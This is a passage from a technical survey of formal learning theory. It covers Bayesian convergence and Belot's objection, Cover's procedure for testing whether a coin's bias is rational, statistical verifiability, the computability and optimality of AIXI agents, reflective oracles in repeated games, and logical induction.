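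One of Belot's examples is the question of whether a sequence of bits, revealed one at a time, is the binary expansion of a rational number. Belot concludes that convergence theorems are a liability for Bayesianism, because they require an agent to be certain of success even when failure is typical.

### Probability against topology

In a 2015 passage that Zaffora Blando quotes, Simon Huttegger replied that topology is about closeness and limit points, while probability is about rational degrees of belief. He saw no reason to expect a general principle connecting them in the way Belot's argument requires.

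The coin example supports this reply. For a fair coin, the streams in which the share of heads tends to one half have probability one, but they form a meagre set. Anyone who expects the actual stream to be typical in Belot's sense must also expect the share of heads not to tend to one half.

Belot's measure also ranks a dogmatic prior above an open-minded one. A Bayesian who is certain that the coin is fair gives "infinitely many heads" probability one and never revises this. This Bayesian is wrong only on the countably many streams where heads stop, so failure is atypical.

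Huttegger also proposed describing events with metric Boolean algebras, which avoid distinctions that would take infinitely many observations to draw. In such an algebra, the distance between two events is the probability that exactly one of them happens, and events at distance zero count as the same. A failure set of probability zero is then the same as the impossible event. This removes Belot's objection, but a reliabilist will not accept the proposal, since the dispute is about whether to ignore such failures.

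Other Bayesians accept that an agent should be able to doubt its own future success. Nielsen and Stewart (2019) argue in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that a prominent reply to Belot attacks a version of his argument that he does not endorse, and that a more compelling version exists. According to Zaffora Blando, they suggest giving up countable additivity, the axiom that Kelly blamed.

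### The old boundary returns

Zaffora Blando asks which hypotheses are open to Belot's objection. The positive results assume that the prior has *full support*, meaning it gives every finite record a positive probability. A Bayesian with such a prior succeeds on a typical set of streams for every hypothesis that is decidable in the limit (Borel Δ2).

The proof uses a theorem of René Baire, which implies that on typical streams some finite record settles a Δ2 hypothesis. From then on, any prior with full support gives the hypothesis a credence of 0 or 1. This is less reassuring than it sounds. For "no heads ever", the typical streams contain a head, which refutes the hypothesis. A learner has to generalize beyond the evidence only on the all-tails stream. The Bayesian who is certain that the coin is fair fails on that stream, but this does not affect whether success is typical.

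The positive result no longer holds above Δ2. Zaffora Blando considers *computable priors*, meaning priors for which a program can calculate the probability of any finite record to any desired accuracy. For every computable prior with full support, there is a Σ2 hypothesis on which success is meagre, whether or not the prior is open-minded in Belot's sense.

The hypothesis is that the stream is random with respect to the prior. In 1966, Per Martin-Löf defined a random stream as one that passes every test, where a test is a list of arithmetical Σ1 sets, generated by a program, in which the nth set has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. A stream fails the test if it belongs to every set on the list. For a fair coin, the nth set might contain the streams that begin with n tails, so only the all-tails stream fails the test.

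The random streams have probability one, so the Bayesian is certain from the start that the stream is random and stays certain whatever happens. This certainty is correct only if the stream is random. But nonrandom streams are topologically typical, because a single universal test detects all of them, and every record can be extended to one that guarantees the stream belongs to any given set in that test.

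Randomness also helps to identify the streams on which a Bayesian succeeds. Lévy's theorem gives a different set of exceptions for each hypothesis and does not describe any of them. Zaffora Blando looks for a single set of streams on which the Bayesian succeeds for a whole class of problems. A stream is *Kurtz random* if it belongs to every arithmetical Σ1 set to which the prior gives probability one. On every Kurtz random stream, the Bayesian's estimates converge to the truth for all quantities that a program can calculate from the stream to any accuracy, even if the program fails on a set of probability zero. The Kurtz random streams have probability one, and if the prior has full support, they are also typical.

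For arithmetical Δ2 hypotheses, the corresponding streams are the *1-generic* ones. On such a stream, each arithmetical Σ1 hypothesis is settled as true or false by some finite record. Every Bayesian with full support converges to the truth about all arithmetical Δ2 hypotheses on these streams. The streams are typical, but they all fail Martin-Löf's universal test, so a Bayesian with a computable prior is certain that it will not encounter one.

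### Weaker standards without a prior

Lévy's theorem does not apply to claims that the entire data stream does not settle. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, returns to the ravens but asks about all ravens, including those nobody will ever observe. Even if every observed raven is black, a white one may stay hidden forever. The data stream is the same whether or not such a raven exists, so no method can be right in both cases. A Bayesian cannot learn which case is actual either, because the ratio of the two cases' probabilities never changes.

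For observed ravens, Lin could require stability as well as convergence. Here Lin needs a weaker mode of convergence that some method can achieve but that still rules out concluding from a run of black ravens that not all ravens are black.

Statistics also uses a weaker standard. No estimator is sure to settle on the exact bias of a coin, but the share of heads is *consistent*, meaning that for any margin of error and any probability below one, enough tosses will bring the estimate within that margin with at least that probability. Lin finds this standard in an 1878 paper by Peirce.

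The probability here is a physical chance, and the guarantee has to hold whatever the coin's true bias is. Lin (2024), in *Internalist Reliabilism in Statistics and Machine Learning*, therefore counts classical statistics as reliabilist, with the distributions that the background assumptions allow replacing the possible data streams. A Bayesian can meet the same kind of standard by satisfying David Freedman's 1963 condition, which requires credences to have a high chance of converging to the truth under every distribution considered possible. This condition restricts which priors are acceptable, whereas Lévy's theorem holds for any prior, with probability measured by that prior.

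### Is the bias a rational number?

Suppose that the tosses are independent and that the coin has a fixed probability p of landing heads, called its *bias*. With probability one, heads never comes up if p is 0 and comes up infinitely often if p is greater than 0. The original question is now easy, because a method can answer "infinitely often" as soon as it sees a head.

It is much harder to find out whether p is rational. The share of heads is always a rational number, and every interval around it contains both rational and irrational numbers. Yet Cover (1973), in *On Determining the Irrationality of the Mean of a Random Variable*, described a procedure that makes only finitely many mistakes, with chance one, for every rational bias and almost every irrational one. One version works as follows:

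1. List the fractions from 0 to 1 in order of their denominators.
2. After j⁵ tosses, for each j in turn, form an interval around the share of heads. After n tosses, the interval extends slightly more than √(ln ln n / 2n) in each direction.
3. Find the first fraction on the list that lies in the interval. If it is among the first j fractions, conjecture that it is the bias. Otherwise, conjecture that the bias is irrational.
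4. Keep this conjecture until the next checkpoint.

The width comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that the interval contains p from some point on with probability one. If p is a fraction, the shrinking interval eventually excludes every fraction listed before p. Once j has also passed p's position on the list, the procedure always conjectures p.

If p is irrational and the interval contains it, the procedure can go wrong at checkpoint j only if p is very close to one of the first j fractions. The numbers this close have a total length of at most 4j times half the interval's width. The sum of these lengths over all checkpoints is finite. Therefore the numbers that are too close at infinitely many checkpoints have total length zero, and for every other irrational p the mistakes eventually stop.

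One of the exceptions is 0.110001000..., which has a 1 in decimal places 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on. Cutting it off after a late enough 1 leaves a fraction so close to it that the procedure adopts that fraction for a while, and this happens infinitely often.

Cover reports that David Blackwell reached the same result by a Bayesian method, which assigns some prior probability to each fraction and spreads the rest over the irrational numbers. The credence that p is rational then converges to the truth with probability one, by a theorem of Joseph Doob closely related to Lévy's. Cover preferred a procedure that makes the role of simplicity explicit. It adopts the simplest explanation, unless even that is too complex for the accuracy of the data.

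Cover applied this to physics. In 1951, the physicist Lenz noted that the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's was very close to 6π⁵, about 1836.118. The measured value in Cover's paper is 1836.109, with an error of 0.011. Cover's rule of thumb is to accept such a formula only if its position in a list of formulas, multiplied by the error of measurement, is much less than one. A match to one part in 100,000 means little if physicists could have tried 100,000 formulas. The modern value, about 1836.153, rules out Lenz's formula.

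### Why there must be exceptions

No procedure can succeed for every bias. Suppose a procedure's chance of answering "rational" tends to one for every rational bias. For each m, the set of biases for which this chance exceeds one half at some stage after m contains every rational bias. The set is also open, because the chance of any answer after a given number of tosses varies continuously with the bias. Its complement is therefore nowhere dense.

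The biases that belong to this set for every m are typical, in the same topological sense as before. Since the rational numbers are countable, some of these biases are irrational, and for them the procedure keeps having a better than even chance of answering "rational". So Cover's exceptional set has length zero but is typical among the possible biases. Belot found the same conflict between two measures of size for data streams.

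Kulkarni and Zeitouni (1990) extended Cover's approach to some uncountable sets of special values. Devroye and Lugosi (2002) point out that these definitions of success are asymmetric, because they allow exceptions on only one side of the question. Dembo and Peres (1994), in *A Topological Criterion for Hypothesis Testing*, allow no exceptions on either side. They proved that if each of the two hypotheses is a countable union of closed sets, there is a test that, under every distribution considered, makes only finitely many errors with probability one.

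The closed sets here belong to the *weak topology* on probability distributions. A sequence of distributions converges in this topology if the average of every bounded continuous function converges. For coins, this means the biases converge.

The set of rational biases is a countable union of single points, each of which is closed. The set of irrational biases is not a countable union of closed sets, so the criterion fails. But if the inquirer knows that p is either rational or the sum of a rational number and √2, a test exists, because both sets are countable. The test can list the numbers of both kinds together and answer according to whether the first one that fits the data is rational.

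Dembo and Peres proved the converse only for distributions with sufficiently well-behaved densities. Some such condition is necessary. If each possible distribution always produces one particular number, a single exact observation reveals whether that number is rational, even though the irrational numbers are not a countable union of closed sets.

### Statistical verifiability

Genin and Kelly rebuilt the lower levels of the hierarchy for statistical data, replacing certainty, which random data can seldom provide, with a bound on the chance of error. A hypothesis about the distribution is *statistically verifiable* if, for every α > 0, some sequence of tests accepts it with probability at most α at every sample size when it is false, and with probability tending to one as the sample grows when it is true.

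The tests must also be *feasible*. When the observations are measurements, the data must have zero chance of falling exactly on the boundary between two verdicts, because no measurement of finite precision could settle such a case. Assuming the possible outcomes can be divided in a way that respects this condition, Genin and Kelly proved that a hypothesis is statistically verifiable exactly when it is open in the weak topology.

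The hypothesis that the bias is greater than 1/2 is open. A test can accept it after n tosses if the share of heads exceeds 1/2 by at least √(ln(π²n²/6α) / 2n). For α = 0.05 and 1,000 tosses, this requires a share of about 59.3%. If the hypothesis is false, the probability of accepting it after n tosses is at most 6α/(π²n²). These bounds add up to α over all n, so the probability of ever accepting it is at most α. If the hypothesis is true, the required margin shrinks towards zero, and with probability one the test accepts it at every toss from some point on.

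"The bias is exactly 1/2" is not open. Suppose a test accepts it with a chance above α when it is true. If the bias is instead slightly different from 1/2, the hypothesis is false, but for a small enough difference the chance of acceptance barely changes and stays above α. The same argument works for any hypothesis that is not open. But "exactly 1/2" is closed, so it is statistically refutable.

The counterpart of Kelly's theorem for success in the limit is that a hypothesis is statistically verifiable in the limit exactly when it is a countable union of closed sets in the weak topology. "The bias is rational" is such a union. A method can verify it by always conjecturing the first listed fraction in Cover's interval, with no cutoff. If the bias is rational, the method settles on it with probability one. If not, the method eventually drops every fraction. Cover's cutoff allows the procedure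 to settle on "irrational", but also makes it fail for some irrational biases.

Genin and Kelly allow a test to fail on some data streams, but those streams must have chance zero under the true distribution. For example, a fair coin could land tails forever, and the test would then be wrong about it. This requirement holds for every distribution. Blackwell's Bayesian also exempts a set of biases to which the prior gives probability zero, which is why the question of whether a coin's bias is rational appears solvable again.

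Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements*, remove the restriction on distributions. Their tests can suspend judgement, and a measurement of finite precision must be enough to confirm either of the other two verdicts. A test of this kind that is right in the limit exists exactly when both hypotheses are countable unions of closed sets. Their examples with coins show how the guarantee improves as the level falls:

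| Possible answers about the bias | Level of the first answer | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, or irrational | Σ2 | No test is right in the limit for every bias |
| Rational, or rational plus √2 | Δ2 | Right in the limit, with no uniform bound on error |
| At most 1/2, or more | Π1 | Also a uniform bound on the chance of error if the first answer is true |
| Below 1/2, or above 1/2 | Δ1 | Uniform bounds on both kinds of wrong verdict, but no limit on how long judgement stays suspended |
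| Below 1/2 − ε, or above 1/2 + ε | Δ1, with a gap | One sample size is enough for every possible bias |

The same criteria apply to causal inference, where researchers often test whether two variables are independent given a third. If the variables have finitely many values, conditional dependence is an open hypothesis, and *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives it as an example of a statistically verifiable one. But Boeken and colleagues prove that if the third variable is continuous, every distribution has others arbitrarily close to it that satisfy conditional independence, and others that violate it. In that case, no finite-precision test is right in the limit for all distributions. Such a test does exist if the distribution of one of the first two variables changes regularly enough with the third, and finite-precision data can also test that assumption.

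## Choosing actions in an unknown computable world

So far, the data stream has not depended on the inquirer's actions. An agent that acts can change what it observes next and may be unable to reverse the change.

In 2000 Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent called AIXI by combining the Solomonoff prior with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. At each step, an agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its *environment* is the rule that determines, possibly with some randomness, the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. A *policy* gives an action for every history of actions, observations and rewards, much as a method gives a conjecture for every finite beginning of a data stream.

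### AIXI and its value function

AIXI predicts rewards with a weighted average of environments, the counterpart of the Solomonoff prior. The average includes every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and simpler environments have more weight. Let E[rₘ] be the expected reward at step m, according to this average and given the history so far, if the agent follows a certain policy. The value of that policy at step t is

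W = (γₜE[rₜ] + γₜ₊₁E[rₜ₊₁] + …) / (γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …)

The discount weights γ make distant rewards count for less. A common choice is geometric discounting, such as γₘ = 0.9ᵐ. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the value between 0 and 1. AIXI follows a policy that maximizes the value after every history.

Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) places several versions of the AIXI agent in the arithmetical hierarchy. A policy's level is that of the set of pairs (h, a) for which the policy chooses action a after history h.

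| Agent | Optimal policy | Policy within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with the value W ("recursive") | Δ3 | Δ2, or limit computable |
| AIXI with Hutter's original value function ("iterative") and discounting | Δ4 | Δ3 |
| An agent that knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Δ2 | Δ1, or computable |

These levels are upper bounds, so AIXI may be somewhat simpler, but it is not computable for any choice of universal machine. The proof uses Putnam's construction with actions in place of bits. Suppose a program computed AIXI's actions. An environment can run this program and give reward 0 as long as the agent's actions match the program's output, and reward 1 forever once they differ. As AIXI follows its program, its expected future reward falls towards 0. But this environment is computable, so it has some positive weight w in the average, and deviating always has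 a value of at least w. AIXI must therefore deviate eventually, which contradicts the assumption.

One source of AIXI's complexity is ties between actions. Like M's predictions, an action's value is a ratio of two numbers that a program can approximate from below, so the program's estimates of the value converge. Good enough estimates will rank a better action above a worse one, but if two actions are equally good, no estimate can establish that, and the one that looks better may keep changing. Either action would do, but breaking ties by a fixed rule requires knowing when there is a tie. This requirement raises the agent's level in the arithmetical hierarchy by one, even if the agent knows its environment.

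An agent that accepts a small loss avoids this problem. With an oracle for the halting problem, a program can calculate each value to any accuracy and choose the action with the highest estimate. If it reduces the allowed error at each step, it can keep the total loss below ε. The resulting policy is limit computable, as is anything a program can compute with this oracle.

The other source is the possibility that the environment ends, which happens when its program stops producing output. Hutter's original value function adds up the rewards until step m only over histories that reach step m, and then lets m grow, so in effect it counts rewards only in futures that last forever. Suppose one action brings a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another brings 0.01 and then 0 forever. The iterative version of AIXI gives the first action a value of 0 and chooses the second, while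 the recursive version chooses the first. Counting only futures that last forever adds the same quantifier that raised the level of the Solomonoff prior without finite outputs.

### Acting optimally in the end

The table grades how hard it is to compute AIXI's choices. A reliabilist would ask instead whether any policy is guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every computable environment.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this guarantee. A policy's *shortfall* at each step is the highest value that any policy could achieve from the current history in the true environment, minus the policy's own value. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* for a class of environments if its shortfall tends to 0 in every environment in the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment in the class, its average shortfall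 over the first n steps tends to 0 as n grows. The weak version allows a policy to keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps with such mistakes tends to 0.

For any computable discount weights, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for all deterministic computable environments. Suppose, for example, that the discount weights are 0.9ᵐ and the agent can go up or down. In the first environment, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0. Three downs in a row reduce the value by at least 0.13, so a strongly asymptotically optimal policy makes such a run only finitely often. Let T be a step after which it makes no more of them. The second environment is the same, except that after step T, three downs in a row make every later down give a reward of 1. The policy never makes such a run after step T, so it gets at most 1/2 per step, while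 always going down from then on has a value of at least 0.9³, or about 0.73. The argument also covers uncomputable policies, because the second environment depends on the policy only through the number T and is therefore still computable.

However, it does not work against an agent that randomizes, since there may be no such T. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called Inq whose shortfall tends to 0 with probability one in every computable environment, including random ones. Inq considers exploratory plans of every length and is more likely to follow those from which it expects to learn more. Its chance of exploring tends to 0 because there is only a finite amount to learn. It decides at each step whether to continue a plan. If it committed to long plans, its value would drop sharply each time it started one.

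The proof requires a bounded horizon, meaning that for any ε > 0 there is a number m such that, at every time step, the next m steps carry all but a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight. Geometric discounting satisfies this. Cohen and his coauthors suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can achieve strong optimality for this class.

Lattimore and Hutter's own agent achieves the weak version for deterministic environments with geometric discounting. It uses identification by enumeration, acting optimally for the first environment in a list of all computable ones that fits its history. At each step t, it also has a 1/t chance of starting about log t steps of random actions. The agent eventually settles on one environment, possibly the wrong one. Suppose its policy for that environment fell well short of optimal for a share of the time that did not tend to zero. Then infinitely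 many bursts of random actions would start at such times, and in one of them the agent would happen to act optimally for the true environment. The results would contradict the environment it had settled on. So even if that environment is wrong, acting on it is nearly optimal almost all the time.

Some discount weights make even the weak version impossible. If γₖ = 1/(k(k + 1)), the steps from t to 2t − 1 carry half of the weight remaining at time t. A reward that the agent can reach only by exploring for t steps is still worth having, so the agent would have to explore for another t steps. Exploration would then take up a non-vanishing share of its time.

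### The garden and the pit

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. A simple example shows what goes wrong.

An agent stands at a bridge and can stay or cross. Each step on the near side gives a reward of 1/2. Once the agent crosses, it can never return, and its actions no longer make any difference. The far side gives a reward of 1 at every step in one environment, the garden, and 0 at every step in another, the pit.

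The weights in AIXI's average depend on the universal machine, and some machine gives the pit 90% of the total weight. The value of crossing is then at most 0.1, while the value of always staying is at least 0.45. Staying produces the same rewards it would produce in the pit environment, so the pit's weight never falls and AIXI never crosses. If AIXI is in the garden, its shortfall is 1/2 forever.

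Orseau proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is weakly asymptotically optimal for the class of all computable environments, whatever the prior. Leike and Hutter explain that such an agent learns the value of its own policy but generally doesn't learn what would happen if it acted differently.

An asymptotically optimal agent avoids this failure, but it can trap itself. In the garden, it must eventually cross. The pit looks the same from the near side, so the agent crosses there too and gets 0 forever. It finds out where it is after one step, but by then it can't undo the crossing. Its shortfall from then on is still 0, because no policy could do better from inside the pit. Cohen and his coauthors point out that even an agent that kills itself at the first step, and gets reward 0 from then on, counts as asymptotically optimal.

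If we measure losses from the start instead, no agent does well in both environments. Always staying loses 1/2 in the garden, and crossing at once loses 1/2 in the pit. To minimize the worst-case expected loss, an agent can toss a fair coin at the first step to decide whether to cross or stay forever, which gives an expected loss of 1/4 in each environment.

The hypothesis that the far side is a garden is easy by the standards of earlier sections, because one observation settles it. But the agent must take an irreversible action to make this observation, and is then no longer free to use the answer. A passive inquirer, by contrast, can replace a wrong conjecture later. Such irreversible actions are also a concern in AI alignment.

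Guarantees about total reward therefore require assumptions that exclude traps. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, considers environments in which an agent can recover from its mistakes. An agent using *Thompson sampling* picks an environment at random according to its current credences, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again. In recoverable environments, its *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy, grows more slowly than the number of steps.

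A much weaker standard is *Pareto optimality*, which requires only that no other policy do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike shows that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If another policy acts differently after some history, there is a computable environment that produces this history and then gives reward 1 forever after the first policy's action and 0 forever after the other's. Schulte's way of improving any failing method has no counterpart here, because it requires that conjectures not affect the data.

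### Grading agents and grading problems

Leike and Hutter's levels classify a single agent by how hard its actions are to compute. In Kelly's tradition, levels classify problems and determine whether any method can solve them. Neither kind of level determines the other.

Two agents can both be limit computable (Δ2) even though only the one that explores solves the problem. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that adds exploration to AIXI. When it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which gradually falls to 0, it follows the most informative policy for a while. Otherwise it takes one step towards reward. Leike and Hutter made this agent limit computable by replacing its optimal policies with near-optimal ones. Their version is weakly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments, including random ones, provided that its horizon grows slowly enough, as it does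 with geometric discounting. Recursive AIXI also has a limit-computable version, within 0.1 of optimal, but if its prior gives the pit 90% of the weight, it never crosses the bridge, even in the garden environment.

Conversely, a trivial problem can have very complex solutions. Suppose the agent knows that every action always gives a reward of 1/2. Every policy is then optimal, including one that goes up at step n if program n halts on every input and down otherwise. That policy is not even limit computable. Part of AIXI's complexity likewise comes from how it breaks ties, which does not affect its expected reward.

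We can combine the two approaches by asking how complex the simplest successful agent must be. No computable agent is weakly optimal in every computable environment. Given any computable policy, a computable environment can run it and give a reward of 1 for every action that differs from the policy's choice and 0 for every action that matches, so the policy's value is always 1 below the optimum. Limit computability is enough under geometric discounting, because Leike and Hutter's agent is limit computable and weakly optimal in that setting.

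But limit computability is less useful to an agent than to an inquirer. A program can keep revising its estimate of the best action at step 10, but the agent has to act at step 10 and cannot take the action back when the estimate changes. An agent that always acts after a fixed amount of calculation is computable, and some computable environment defeats it at every step. Lattimore and Hutter reply that such an environment is about as complex as the agent itself, and that the world does not generally seem to be adversarial, except in environments that contain other learning agents.

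### Agents that predict one another

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. The first wins if the choices match, and otherwise the second wins. A player who follows a deterministic program loses every round to an opponent who can run that program in advance. If each player tries to run the other's program, neither calculation ends.

A Bayesian player can learn to predict an opponent if its prior gives the opponent's actual strategy a positive probability, called a *grain of truth*. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied infinitely repeated games in which every player's prior contains a grain of truth and every player acts optimally given its beliefs. They proved that play comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing only its own strategy.

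AIXI does not meet this condition when it faces a copy of itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that AIXI averages only over environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, which excludes any environment containing another AIXI. Adding the missing environment does not help, because it changes the first agent's beliefs and so may change its best policy. The second agent then has to take the new policy into account, and so on. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

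Small classes are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. One suitable class consists of the strategies that cooperate until some step t, or forever, but defect permanently once anyone defects. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the other is using, some strategy in the class is a best response.

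Benya Fallenstein and coauthors made a much larger class possible in 2015 by inventing *reflective oracles*. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, such as whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. It answers "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is less, and may answer at random if the two are equal. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle says "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

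Leike and coauthors showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses such oracles to solve the grain-of-truth problem. It fixes one of them and considers all strategies that a randomizing program can carry out with it. This class includes every computable strategy, and all its members are limit computable.

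The class also contains exactly optimal responses, and ties between actions do not add a level of complexity as they do for AIXI. An agent can ask the oracle which of two actions has the higher value. If the values differ, the oracle answers correctly, and if they are equal, it does not matter which action the oracle picks.

The class contains a mixture that gives positive weight to every strategy in it. This is consistent with Sterkenburg's conclusion that no level of the arithmetical hierarchy contains a universal predictor for that level, because the class is not a full level of the hierarchy. Putnam's construction also does not carry over, since it assumes that a program can always find out which bit the predictor considers less likely. When the predictor's probability for a bit is near one half, a reflective oracle may give random answers, so the program produces random bits, whose probabilities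 the mixture can learn.

Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players who use this mixture as their prior satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition in any computable repeated game. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round eventually choose heads about half the time. Another theorem covers players who do not know the game, or even that there are other players. If they all use Thompson sampling, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to one for any ε > 0. These strategies are limit computable, and the result holds for every computable game.

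Earlier theorems seemed to rule this out. John Nachbar proved that in many repeated games, no class of strategies can meet four conditions at once. One condition is that for every randomizing strategy, the class also contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the first gives more than some minimum probability. The reflective class violates this condition because one of its strategies queries the oracle at step t for what the tth program would do and then does the opposite, so no deterministic strategy in the class can always agree with it. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that adding small random amounts to the payoffs prevents convergence, because the players are then almost never indifferent between actions and have no reason to randomize. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it does not allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs.

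The main weakness is that all players must use the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and they can disagree about programs that never halt. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for independent players but suggest it may be more reasonable for members of the same culture or parts of a single mind.

Meulemans and colleagues propose agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. If it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. In standard game theory, each player takes the other's choice as fixed, so both defect.

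The hypotheses must include universes that contain the agent, so the grain-of-truth problem returns. Meulemans and colleagues report that in 2025 Wyeth and Hutter studied a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions with an ordinary Solomonoff mixture. This agent's behaviour lies outside the mixture's hypotheses, and the agent fails to learn from some uncomputable sequences of actions and observations. Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem in two ways. They extend the work on reflective oracles, and they prove the existence of a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor whose hypotheses include universes in which agents use the same predictor.

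They prove that agents with a grain of truth converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs. These beliefs become accurate about what happens but can remain wrong about actions the agent never takes, just as AIXI can remain wrong about the far side of the bridge.

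## Judging sentences of arithmetic without a proof

David Hume separated relations of ideas, which reasoning alone can establish, from matters of fact, which depend on experience. On this view, mathematics has no problem of induction. *Computational Epistemology* rejects the distinction, comparing the claim that a program will never halt with the claim that bread will never stop nourishing. Both claims are refutable but not verifiable. The main difference is that one can investigate the program by running it, without observing the outside world.

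So "this program never halts" is an inductive problem for computable methods, with the results of computation as its data.

### Answering "never halts" until the program halts

A simple rule is to run the program, output "never halts" as long as it is running, and switch to "halts" if it stops. This rule is right in the limit about every program and changes its answer at most once. It also works for every arithmetical Π1 sentence, because each is true exactly when some search never succeeds. For Goldbach's conjecture, the search is for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and for "Peano arithmetic is consistent", it is for a contradiction among the consequences of the standard axioms for whole numbers.

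In *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, Godziszewski defends such rules by comparing them with ordinary mathematical practice. To find out whether a sentence is a theorem, one can answer "no" until a proof turns up and "yes" from then on. Godziszewski argues that anyone who accepts this method should also accept one that may switch once from "yes" to "no".

Kelly (2003), in *Uncomputability*, recommends judging formal questions by convergence, as learning theorists judge empirical ones, and argues that Ockham's razor is useful for both. On the halting question, for example, a method that starts with "halts" can be forced to change its mind twice, once more than the simple rule of answering "never halts" until the program halts. A program with access to its own code can run the method on itself and halt only after the method answers "never halts". The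 method must eventually give that answer, because otherwise the program would run forever and the method would be wrong about it. Once the program halts, the method must switch back to "halts". A reviewer of the published version, *Uncomputability* (2004), noted that the comparison with induction would not surprise computability theorists.

### Sentences of level 2

For any single sentence, either the trivial program that outputs "true" forever or the one that outputs "false" forever is right. The difficulty is finding one program that works for a whole class of sentences.

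No program can take every Π2 sentence of the form "program p halts on every input" and output guesses that eventually settle on its correct truth value. For example, suppose a program runs p on one input after another, outputting "true" each time p halts and "false" while p is still running. If p halts on every input, these outputs may keep changing forever.

Every other computable method fails too. For any such method, one can write a program p that, on input n, runs the method on the sentence "p halts on every input" and halts once it finds an output of "false" after stage n. If the method settles on "false", p halts on every input, so the sentence is true. If it settles on "true", p runs forever on all large enough inputs, so the sentence is false. This is the same argument as in the swan problem, with p in the role of the demon.

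The simple rule can judge each Π1 sentence correctly in the limit, but no program can do the same for everything that follows from Peano arithmetic and the true Π1 sentences. Robert Jeroslow proved in 1975 that the theory made up of these consequences is not limit computable.

To see why, suppose that a program p runs forever on some input, say 7. Then "p never halts on input 7" is a true Π1 sentence, so the theory contains it and its consequence "p fails to halt on some input". Since the theory contains only true sentences, it contains "p fails to halt on some input" exactly when that sentence is true. A program that could recognize the theory's sentences in the limit could therefore decide in the limit whether any given program halts on every input, which is impossible.

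Godziszewski shows that adding only the Π1 sentences that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute produces the same theory. No program can learn the full set of these sentences' consequences, but the simple rule is right in the limit about each of the sentences themselves. Godziszewski's conclusion that undecidable sentences are not learnable is therefore too strong.

### A market in sentences

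Ordinary probability theory requires a reasoner's probabilities to respect all logical consequences from the start. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as confident about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) propose a weaker standard that a program can meet. They developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment, and slides of the same title by Garrabrant, Critch and colleagues list AI safety as one motivation.

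"Logical Induction" describes an imaginary stock market in which a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Each day, a program sets a price for every sentence, which serves as the sentence's probability. A theorem prover also publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, the list might contain everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.

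Each trader is a program that places orders every day, and its computing time on day n is bounded by a polynomial in n. A *world* is an assignment of truth values that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem published so far true. A trader's shares have a value in each world. The trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, over all days and all the worlds still possible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a *logical inductor* if no such trader exploits it.

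For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents. A trader that buys one share a day makes 50 cents on each share once the theorem prover has published the sentence, so it exploits the market.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the theorem prover publishes "A or B", these shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, even if neither A nor B is ever proved.

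Garrabrant and colleagues construct a computable logical inductor. Their program lists all efficiently computable traders, limits what each can lose, and combines their orders into those of one trader, giving less weight to traders further down the list. On day n, it searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world, so the combined trader's total gain stays below $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so none of them can.

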